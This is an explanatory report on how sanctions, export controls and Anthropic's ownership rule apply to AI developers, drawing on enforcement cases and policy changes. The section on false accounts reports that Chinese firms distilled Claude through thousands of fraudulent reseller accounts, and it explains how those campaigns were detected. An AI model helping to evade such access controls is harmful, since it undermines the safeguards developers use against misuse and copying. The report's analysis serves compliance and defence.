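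Better data can help more than a different threshold. Suppose the developer also has reliable birth dates, and comparing them removes 95% of the false alerts at the middle setting but also 2% of the true ones. It would then have about 970 true alerts and 2,500 false ones, which is more true alerts and fewer false ones than at the high threshold. But the developer would have to ask 10 million people for their birth dates and have a way to check the answers.

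Analysts also make mistakes. If they wrongly clear one true match in twenty, they let through about 50 of the 990 that the software found, five times as many as the software missed. Tired staff who know that 98% of alerts are false could easily do worse. The illustration also assumes that sanctioned customers give their real names, and many of those in the Microsoft case did not.

### How Microsoft supplied blocked customers

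On 6 April 2023 Microsoft settled with OFAC and BIS over sales that its own staff had discovered and reported. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between July 2012 and April 2019. The agency uses "apparent violation" for conduct that it believes broke the rules but settles without a formal finding. Microsoft and its Irish and Russian subsidiaries had sold or activated software, or provided related services, worth $12,105,189.79. Of the apparent violations, 1,252 involved the sanctions on Russia and Crimea, 54 those on Cuba, 30 those on Iran and three those on Syria.

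Much of the screening problem came from the way Microsoft sold software in bulk. In Russia, its local subsidiary found customers and helped negotiate the deals, but an independent reseller agreed the final price and signed the contract. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year, and the reseller billed the customer. In some of these sales programs, Microsoft never obtained complete or accurate information about who the customer was, so it could not reliably check the customer against the sanctions list.

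Microsoft was still providing services to blocked customers after the reseller had closed the sale, because customers downloaded the software, activated it with a product key and came back for updates. These services relied partly on servers in the United States.

Microsoft's screening also failed when it did know the customer. The system did not combine information held in separate databases, such as a company's address and its tax number. It missed common variations of listed names and did not recognise sanctioned parties' names in Cyrillic or Chinese, although many customers in Russia and China placed orders in those scripts. It also missed unlisted companies that belonged to listed owners. Microsoft was sometimes slow to screen existing customers after OFAC changed the list.

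Some employees in Russia deliberately bypassed the controls. In 2014 OFAC listed Stroygazmontazh, a Russian oil and gas contractor, and Microsoft's screening stopped one of the contractor's subsidiaries from becoming a customer. The employees then placed the orders under a pseudonym, which name screening cannot catch at any match threshold.

The export case was smaller. According to BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023), Microsoft Russia employees caused another Microsoft subsidiary, seven times between December 2016 and December 2017, to sell software licenses that gave access to two organisations on the Entity List. One was a federal body involved in building the bridge from Russia to Crimea, and the other was United Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds the Russian navy's warships. Staff ordered licenses for the federal body in the names of unlisted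 parties and added the shipbuilder's licenses to agreements with unlisted affiliates.

### The penalty and the repairs

OFAC could have fined Microsoft up to $404,646,121.89. Because Microsoft had reported the violations itself and OFAC judged the case "non-egregious", the agency's guidelines set the base penalty at half the value of each transaction, which came to $5,960,531.72. This is slightly less than half of the total sales involved, probably because the guidelines cap the amount for any one violation. After weighing the circumstances, OFAC settled for half the base penalty, $2,980,265.86, which was about a quarter of the sales and less than 1% of the maximum.

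OFAC could have imposed a harsher penalty, as it found that Microsoft had shown "reckless disregard" for sanctions, had reason to know what was happening, and had helped more than 100 blocked parties. In Microsoft's favour, the agency had no evidence that managers in the United States knew of the sales, and the company had uncovered them through a review it began itself. Microsoft reviewed thousands of transactions and used more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to read the correspondence.

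BIS imposed a further $624,013 and credited Microsoft with $276,382 of that because of the OFAC settlement. The combined bill was $3,327,896.86.

Microsoft closed the blocked parties' accounts and deactivated their license keys. It also dismissed or otherwise disciplined the Russian employees responsible. The old screening system looked at individual transactions, while the new one collects data from an outside party's first contact with the company and keeps checking it. A team that works in 16 foreign languages researches difficult matches using corporate records and physical and email addresses. Microsoft has shared some of the team's findings with a company that sells screening lists, so other subscribers also benefit.

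Until Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022, a "High Risk Deal Desk" had to clear Russian service contracts before anyone signed them. Its staff looked for the final customer and worked out who would benefit from the deal. Microsoft also cut the number of Russian resellers and vetted those it kept. It reorganised trade compliance into three lines and introduced quarterly testing. Independent testing matters here because the Russian sales staff evaded a control that they were part of.

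### Resellers and embedded AI

An AI developer that sells through a cloud company or another reseller may know as little about its final customers as Microsoft did. Embedded products make this worse. Suppose a travel company builds a model into its booking assistant, and its server in Frankfurt passes travellers' questions to the developer. The developer sees requests from a single customer, and its location check finds Frankfurt even if the traveller is in Crimea.

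In the Microsoft case, OFAC advised that companies need "sufficient visibility into end users" with whom they may have a continuing relationship, including through services after the first sale. Access to an AI model is almost entirely an ongoing service, whereas Microsoft's customers could run much of its software on their own machines.

The continuing connection lets a developer cut off an account as soon as it learns who is behind it. To find out, the developer can require partners to screen their users, ask for each user's country or a stable identifier with each request, and audit some partners' records. Partners may resist; a travel company, for example, has little reason to give its customer list to a supplier that might later compete with it. The developer can reduce its risk by contract, but OFAC can still pursue it if a partner's screening fails.

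Even a small contribution to someone else's product can count as an apparent sanctions violation. Haas Automation, a Californian maker of machine tools, paid $1,044,781 in January 2025 to settle 21 apparent violations. OFAC (2025) found that Haas had indirectly supplied blocked Russian companies with one machine, 13 orders of spare parts, and seven authorization codes for machines they owned. OFAC counted the codes alongside the hardware, although such codes are more like API keys than machine tools.

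### Sanctions cases in 2025 and 2026

OFAC announced 14 settlements or penalties in 2025. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* puts the total above $265 million, including more than $215 million from one case against GVA Capital, a venture capital firm. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes sanctions as an exception to the Trump administration's broader pullback from regulatory enforcement. No publicly reported OFAC action from 2025 through November 2026 appears to concern a developer of AI models.

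Some of the cases involve software. Exodus, whose wallet program lets people hold and trade cryptocurrency, agreed in December 2025 to pay $3,103,360 for 254 apparent violations. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* explains that Exodus's support staff had helped users in Iran, in some instances to reach other companies' currency exchanges through the wallet. In September 2026 an unnamed US resident settled for $1,427,230 over conduct that included advising the managers of an Iranian software company, according to Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC Update, Part 3* (2026).

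The closest case to an AI developer is Extreme Networks, an American networking equipment company that describes its business as AI and cloud networking. Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026) describes how Extreme's Russian subsidiary bought a set of customer contracts in March 2018. One customer was MMZA, a missile manufacturer. OFAC had blocked MMZA's majority owner in 2014, which also blocked MMZA under OFAC's ownership rule. Extreme's compliance staff reviewed the purchase but did not notice that MMZA was blocked.

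Over the next three years the Russian subsidiary arranged nine more orders for MMZA and recorded another company, DEMZ, as the customer on all of them. American staff screened every order. Seven of the nine contained MMZA email addresses or the address of its Moscow office. Twice in 2020 the staff asked a distributor for the customer's website and received MMZA's. When the staff asked about MMZA's apparent military ties, the distributor said there had been a mistake and sent a different website, and the staff approved the orders. The orders passed screening under the false name, but someone who read the rest of the paperwork had a good chance of catching the deception.

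OFAC called Extreme's case "egregious", which raised the base penalty to half the statutory maximum even though Extreme had disclosed the violations. The final penalty was about $170,000 per violation, compared with roughly $2,200 for Microsoft. If OFAC had called Microsoft's case egregious too, Microsoft's base penalty would have been about $202 million instead of $6 million. The classification therefore mattered far more than the number of violations. It also depends heavily on OFAC's judgment, since the agency said both companies had shown reckless disregard but called only Extreme's case egregious.

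The Justice Department took a stricter view of Extreme's disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports that the company came forward because it expected press coverage. As a result, it lost the chance to have prosecutors drop the case, and it agreed to pay about $975,722 in return for a promise not to prosecute. Appel (2026), in *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations*, puts the combined penalties at more than $2.5 million. Of that, Extreme will pay about $2 million because OFAC gives it credit for the criminal fine.

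The lack of a case against an AI developer is weak evidence that developers comply. Microsoft's last apparent violation came four years before its settlement, and Extreme's came more than four years before its own. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so if AI cases take as long, OFAC could still be working on cases from the industry's first years of mass sales. Anthropic has already told investors that it voluntarily disclosed noncompliance of some kind.

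### Europe's ban on AI services to Russia

American sanctions apply to AI mostly because selling access to a model is a service like any other. The European Union named AI services specifically in a ban it adopted on 23 October 2025, as part of its 19th package of sanctions against Russia (European Commission, *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2025). The ban took effect on 25 November and is set out in Regulation 2025/2033, which amends the EU's 2014 regulation on trade with Russia.

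Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) describes the forbidden services as access to AI models, or to platforms for training, fine-tuning (further training an existing model for a particular purpose) and running them. The ban therefore covers an ordinary API request as well as a large training project. The package also bans high-performance computing services, including access to the graphics processors that AI companies use, so a Russian ministry cannot lawfully avoid the first ban by renting European chips for its own model.

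Law firms differ slightly on which customers the ban covers. REVERA's *The EU Council Adopts the 19th Package of Sanctions* emphasises the Russian state sector. Crowell & Moring and Ashurst both say it covers the Russian government and Russian entities, which would include private companies. A cautious developer would follow the wider reading. The package also requires prior authorization for services to the Russian government that the EU has not banned outright, so a supplier that argues its product isn't AI would still need authorization to provide it to the government.

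To comply with this ban, a supplier needs to know where each business customer is established and whether it belongs to the Russian state, because comparing names with a sanctions list will miss a Russian state laboratory or software company that isn't listed. If the customer buys through a reseller in Kazakhstan, the supplier may not learn either fact.

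## Ownership screening and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

A customer's name and address often don't show who owns it. A software company in Singapore may belong to a Russian bank or a Chinese technology group and still pass every name check. Ownership screening traces who holds a customer's shares and applies a rule about how large a stake triggers restrictions. OFAC has such a rule for sanctions, BIS has written one for exports but suspended it, and Anthropic has its own.

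### Anthropic's rule of September 2025

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic already refused customers located in those regions, but some had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) also quotes broader wording from the announcement, which excludes organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions" that Anthropic does not support, wherever they operate.

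According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, Anthropic justifies the ban by arguing that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies. It also fears that these companies will build tools for foreign militaries or use Claude's answers to train competing models. The ban covers both direct customers and organisations that reach Claude through a cloud company.

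Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers is a company policy that goes beyond what the law requires. US law generally allowed an American developer to sell API access to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary if nobody involved was under sanctions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* address company policy and legal restrictions separately. One clause requires customers and their users to follow the Supported Regions Policy, and another forbids giving access to anyone barred under sanctions or export law.

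OFAC can fine Anthropic for accidentally serving a sanctioned company, but accidentally serving the subsidiary of an ordinary Chinese retailer breaks only Anthropic's own rule. The terms let Anthropic end a contract immediately when it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service. For other material breaches, it must give 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, although few customers could change their owners in that time. Anthropic can suspend access during the notice period.

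Some users learned of the rule only a year later. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revised policy that took effect on 12 November. On 11 November, Russian Telegram channels and news outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule had been in place since 2025.

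### Three ways to count ownership

Under its 50 percent rule, OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not itself on a sanctions list. Since its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), OFAC has added together the shares of different blocked owners to determine whether they meet the threshold.

BIS has traditionally used a narrower test for its Entity List. A listed company's foreign branch counted as part of the company, but a legally separate subsidiary did not, unless BIS listed it too. Because BIS worried that listed companies could evade the restrictions by setting up new companies, its *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule, adopted OFAC's method from 29 September 2025. The rule covered companies in which parties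 on the Entity List, parties on a separate list of military end users, or certain sanctioned parties together held 50% or more. An exporter would need the same license for such a company as for its listed owners. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest would apply.

BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, a company's listing does not cover its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS has named them. If the rule returns, it will matter to AI developers mainly when they ship chips or share controlled technology, because BIS does not usually treat remote use of a model as an export.

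Anthropic's threshold is more than 50% ownership, slightly higher than the government rules' threshold of at least 50%. But Anthropic's rule covers many more owners because it considers where a company is headquartered, not whether it is on a list. In this respect it resembles the November 2026 rule on chips for data centers more than the sanctions rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export controls count Hong Kong as part of China.

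When ownership runs through a chain of companies, OFAC and BIS apply the 50% threshold at each link. Suppose a listed company holds 50% of a holding company, which holds 50% of a customer. OFAC and BIS treat the holding company as fully restricted, so its half of the customer counts in full and the customer is restricted too, even though multiplying the shares would give the listed company only a 25% interest. If the listed company instead holds 49% of a holding company that owns all of the customer, the customer passes. Anthropic's announcement covers indirect ownership but gives no formula for chains.

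### A joint venture and a firm with two blocked owners

Suppose a Chinese battery maker and a German carmaker each own half of a joint venture in Singapore. If the battery maker is on no list, neither government rule applies. If OFAC has blocked the battery maker, the joint venture is blocked too. If the battery maker is only on the Entity List, the joint venture faces no restrictions for now but would need licenses if the affiliates rule returned.

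The joint venture passes Anthropic's percentage test in every version, because a stake of exactly half doesn't exceed the 50% threshold, but the wording on control might lead to a different answer. If each parent appoints half the directors and neither can outvote the other, it is hard to argue that China controls the business. Anthropic would have a good case for refusing if the battery maker also appoints a chair with the deciding vote. The wording probably doesn't cover a business that merely depends on one large Chinese customer, because the control must come from the ownership structure.

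Suppose two blocked Russian companies each own 25% of a software firm in Dubai, and a local family owns the rest. OFAC adds the two stakes together and treats the firm as blocked. Anthropic's percentage test would not exclude the firm even if Anthropic also added the stakes, because the test requires more than 50%. This difference has no practical effect, since sanctions law already forbids Anthropic from selling to the firm. If one of the Russian companies genuinely sold a 1% stake in the firm to an outsider, the total would fall to 49% and OFAC's 50 percent rule would no longer apply.

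The table compares these cases with two others.

| Customer's owners | OFAC's rule | BIS affiliates rule, if in force | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted Chinese company, 50% | Not blocked | No added license | Passes on percentage; control may matter |
| Chinese company on the Entity List only, 50% | Not blocked | Same license as for the owner | Passes on percentage; control may matter |
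| Two blocked Russian companies, 25% each | Blocked | License needed if their sanctions programs are covered | Passes on percentage, but the law forbids the sale |
| Unlisted Chinese company, 60% | Not blocked | No added license | Barred |
| Chinese company on the Entity List only, 30%, with shared directors | Not blocked | Red flag to resolve | Passes on percentage; control may matter |

Anthropic's rule makes the most difference in the fourth case, where an ordinary Chinese company has a majority stake in a foreign business. The last case shows that owners can arrange to stay below any threshold. BIS therefore treats a large minority stake or overlapping board membership as a warning sign, and it asked for public comments on whether 50% was too high.

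### Tracing the owners

An analyst usually starts by asking the customer for a chart of its owners, then checks it against company registers, annual reports and commercial ownership databases. The analyst repeats this for each corporate owner until the chain ends in individuals, a government or a company with many small shareholders. Public companies generally disclose their largest shareholders, but private companies may disclose nothing, depending on where they are registered.

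The result of an ownership screening can depend on a single missing record. Suppose the founders of a Singapore design firm hold 45% of it, an electronics group in Shenzhen holds 40%, and a company registered in an offshore jurisdiction that does not publish shareholders holds the remaining 15%. If the Shenzhen group owns the offshore company, it holds 55% of the design firm in total, and Anthropic's rule bars the firm. If the founders' relatives own the offshore company, the Chinese share is 40% and the firm passes.

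If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, the affiliates rule requires it to resolve the question, obtain a license, or find an exception that applies to the listed owner. An exporter applying for a license must describe its research and explain why the research failed. BIS would hold exporters strictly liable for mistakes, even though it acknowledges that some countries offer little accurate ownership data. BIS expected the change to the Entity List to add about 170 license applications a year, but exporters would have to check the owners of far more customers than that.

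The number of accounts makes it hard for Anthropic to check who owns each customer. Dawn reported that the company had more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025. Spending one hour on each would take about 170 analysts a year, and they would have to repeat the checks because owners change. A developer with this many customers would probably have to concentrate on large contracts, resellers and accounts with other warning signs, and accept what most small customers say about their ownership.

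OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes owners who give up property only on paper, so even complete ownership records can mislead. Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire whom the United States sanctioned in 2022, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each benefiting one of his four minor children. Counting shares would have put Potanin's stake at zero. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and kept their funds from moving through US financial institutions.

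OFAC lists several signs of such an arrangement, none of them conclusive, including a transfer to relatives, an unreasonable price, a sale close to the date of the sanctions, and evasive answers about the former owner's role. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension between this approach and the 50 percent rule, because OFAC has blocked a trust that a sanctioned person could direct without owning half of it. The advisory has no legal force of its own, but it suggests that compliance staff cannot safely rely on ownership percentages alone. For sanctions as well as for Anthropic's rule, they may have to consider who actually makes the decisions.

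### False accounts and copied models

Ownership checks examine the organisation that opens an account, so they fail when someone opens it under a false identity. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

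Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mostly concerned reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

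The companies bought access through commercial resale services that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so many accounts may have looked normal on their own. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for repetitive requests and coordinated activity across many accounts.

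Anthropic says it identified the three developers "with high confidence" from IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases evidence from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These details make the accusation fairly credible, but they all come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three had responded publicly at the time. Fortune (2026) asked where improper copying ends and standard industry practice begins. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much they improved the Chinese models.

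OpenAI had made a similar complaint in January 2025, when it told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek.

Reports from the summer of 2026 are more relevant to the ownership rule than the February accusations, because the three developers accused in February are based in China, where Anthropic already refused customers. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) says that Chinese companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says that Ant had unauthorised access to Claude Code. It adds that in mid-June Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another large distillation campaign. These reports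 fit Anthropic's later statement to investors that third parties had circumvented its controls.

Each route calls for a different control. An ownership check can catch an overseas subsidiary that signs up under its own name. If the subsidiary buys through a cloud company, that company has the customer's details and must check ownership itself or share those details with the developer. If a reseller hides the real user behind invented customers, the developer has to rely on patterns in account activity. Anthropic relied mostly on this last approach in responding to the February campaigns. It built software to recognise distillation, shared technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies, and tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which people had most often exploited to open false accounts.

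### OpenAI's approach to access

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, told AFP that no major US AI company had previously imposed a formal, public ban of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that from 20 November 2026 OpenAI requires approval for outside services that give users direct access to its models.

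Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid unapproved resale. A reseller that wants to stay in business has a reason to seek approval and accept conditions on whom it serves, but people who run networks of false accounts will not apply. OpenAI's requirement may still help by reducing the number of legitimate-looking services among which such networks can hide.

Developers that publish their model weights have much less control. They can write regional limits into a license, but they have no account to close once someone has downloaded the weights.

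### Objections to the ownership rule

Anthropic justifies the ban by what a government could force a company to do. Critics can fairly say that the nationality of a company's owners is a poor guide to the danger it poses. A games studio in Singapore with a 60% Chinese parent may have harmless managers who want only help with dialogue, but officials in Beijing could order the parent to hand over data or share its access.

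That argument is reasonable for espionage, military use and the copying of models, because ownership is some evidence of who can give a company orders. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic was particularly concerned about military applications. The rule offers little protection against catastrophic misuse by individuals or small groups, because they are unlikely to have a corporate parent.

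The rule may also affect people it was not written for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a policy based on where users live and who controls their companies, not on citizenship. Yet some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, including one who had passed a review less than two weeks earlier. Others passed similar checks and kept their access. A passport is weak evidence of where its holder lives or who owns the holder's employer. By 12 November Anthropic had published no figures on checks or closures, and these anecdotes cannot show whether nationality influenced its decisions.

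An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Cook expected a modest commercial effect because Chinese groups had already been choosing domestic models, but the executive's estimate suggests that many had not. Anthropic accepted that some of this business would go to competitors. Where a competitor sells an equally capable model, the ban does not limit what the customer can do.

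Other customers may move to Chinese models with downloadable weights. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, made this argument about the US government's June 2026 order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, and the same argument applies to the ownership rule. The Decoder doubted that the rule would have much effect in China until banned American chips allowed much larger training runs than Chinese hardware could support. Losing customers to these models is also a safety problem, because Anthropic can watch for misuse by its own customers but not by people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

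Anthropic replies that access to Claude helps Chinese developers build those models. It also argues that illicitly distilled models probably lack the originals' safeguards, so distillation would spread dangerous capabilities without them. These are good reasons to keep Claude away from rival AI developers and the companies that own them, but weaker reasons to exclude the games studio, which has no model to train. A narrower ban could treat the two differently, but Anthropic would then have to investigate what each customer does as well as who owns it.

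## Model weights as a controlled export, 2025 to 2026

Checks on customers and their owners work only while a developer keeps its model on servers it controls. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without an account and send copies anywhere. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to the US control list under a new classification, ECCN 4E091. It did so in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called this the first export control on AI models in *The Parting Blow*. BIS abandoned the rule before any company had to comply.

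### What the control covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. Exporting them to any destination required a license, as did transferring them between foreign holders. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR, so the rule would probably have applied to a French developer with a large enough model.

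BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to replace. Developers often publish their designs, and competitors can work out much of the rest, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS also noted that someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the model's safeguards.

Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. A private model made by further training a published one was also exempt, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

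A closed model was exempt if its training compute fell below a threshold. The threshold was the compute a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. BIS reasoned that no one would steal a weaker model when a stronger one was freely available. Because the test compared training compute rather than benchmark scores, an inefficiently trained closed model could remain controlled even if it performed worse than the open-weight model.

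A developer needed a license to send controlled weights to a bank in Singapore, but because publication was exempt, it could lawfully post the same weights online, where the bank could download them.

The treatment of private weights depended on where the holder had its headquarters and where it stored them. BIS listed 18 partner countries and territories, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, whose companies could receive weights without a license under certain security conditions. The table applies the rule to hypothetical cases.

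| Who would hold the weights, and where | Treatment |
|---|---|
| German cloud company, in Frankfurt | No license if the site meets the security conditions |
| American cloud company, in Singapore | No license if the site meets the security conditions |
| Singaporean bank, in Singapore | License needed; BIS would normally refuse |
| Singaporean bank, in Frankfurt | License needed; BIS would normally refuse |
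| Chinese company, anywhere abroad | License needed; BIS would normally refuse |
| Nobody new: the Singaporean bank uses an API | No new restriction |

King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) notes that the rule exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the partner countries. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer could therefore have worked with controlled weights without a license, although the same engineer might need one to see a supplier's chip designs.

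### Counting the operations

BIS included a method for estimating training compute. A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations to process a token (a word or part of a word), with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more operations per token, so training on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, 10% below the threshold of 10²⁶. A model of this size would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

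The developer also had to count the operations used for fine-tuning and other later training, and sometimes those used to generate its training data. If more than 10% of the training operations involved unpublished text generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that text. If that model's weights were unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. In this example, an older in-house model with 400 billion parameters generated a fifth of the text.

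| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing 3 trillion tokens with the older model | 0.24 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the older model | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | About 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

The new model's own training stays below the threshold, but adding the older model's contribution puts the total well above it. To classify the weights correctly, the compliance team would have needed to know where the training text came from as well as how long the chips ran.

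The formula works best for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of them, in which case N counts only the parameters in use. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its pre-training would take only 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The computing power used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is harder to estimate because the attempts also take computing power. The attempts probably counted, since BIS wanted developers to include "all steps" of training.

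According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the threshold was about double the training compute of the most advanced models in January 2025. The control would therefore have applied first to the next generation of models.

### What a developer would have had to do

Classification would have started before training, when the research team set its compute budget. Engineers would have logged the operations actually performed, and a classification specialist would have compared the total with the threshold and with the best published model. The specialist could have relied on any guidance from BIS or any technical opinions from two other government bodies, or asked BIS to classify the model. ArentFox Schiff suggested asking BIS to anyone who found self-classification difficult.

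Infrastructure staff would then have had to find every copy of the weights, including backups and versions saved partway through training, and list who could access each one. With that list, the trade compliance team could have checked each foreign holder's headquarters and parent company, and either applied for a license or confirmed that the site met the security conditions.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, sets out those conditions. A foreign site had to meet a federal security standard for highly sensitive systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could not have windows. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, record how people used the systems, and vet everyone with access. It could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the Chinese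 government or military.

The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough for someone to extract the full set in six months or less had to be a narrow API built to prevent this. At two bytes per parameter, the example model's weights occupy 2 terabytes, so extracting them in six months would take about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home broadband. Ordinary backup links can run thousands of times faster, so an operator would have had to redesign or remove many of them.

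Much of this work protects against theft whether or not the law requires it. A developer that doesn't know how many copies of its weights exist cannot guard them all, and a limit on outgoing data slows both foreign spies and dishonest employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have described similar protections in their safety policies.

Counting training operations and filing license applications mainly prove that a transfer is legal. They do less to keep the weights secure, since the example model would be just as useful to a thief if its training had used slightly fewer operations than the threshold. Checking the recipient's headquarters helps a little with both legality and security. It can keep weights away from a company that a hostile government could give orders to, but a trusted German company with careless administrators would still pass the check.

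The rule's biggest gap was that its security conditions applied only to weights stored abroad, because weights kept in the United States had not been exported. A developer could keep its weights on a poorly protected server in Texas without breaking the rule, even though a hacker in another country could steal them. The developer's own security policy would have had to cover that risk.

BIS also added a new red flag for cloud providers. A provider that helped train a controlled model for the American subsidiary of, say, an Indian company was supposed to ask whether the subsidiary planned to send the weights to its parent. The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought this could greatly expand the reach of the EAR, since the training would happen entirely inside the United States.

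### Twenty-two months on the books

Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025 and to meet the security conditions from January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The license requirement for weights therefore never took effect in practice, but it remained in the regulations.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

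The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance in the meantime. A developer could rely on the announcement and ignore 4E091, or it could keep records of its training compute in case a later official took a different view. Keeping records cost less than securing foreign sites, so a cautious developer might reasonably have done only that.

A replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule took longer than expected. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, BIS reminded exporters that the older chip controls still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered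 buyers predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS's promise not to enforce that rule did not affect the requirement.

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also tightened controls on data centers. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept a few of the 2025 provisions on chips, including an exception for manufacturing them. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses remote access to chips but does not mention weights.

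### Controls that can still reach a model

The license requirement based on a model's training compute, which applied to every destination, is no longer in force. Unpublished weights can still need a license, because end-use controls, embargoes and the Entity List can apply to them as to other items.

Designs for advanced AI chips and the software for developing them remain controlled. The control list also covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which is designed to get past a computer's defences, with exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. It may be unclear whether this entry covers the weights of a model trained specifically to write such software. Ordinary training code is probably not on the list, and a developer can usually share it unless the recipient or the intended use is a problem.

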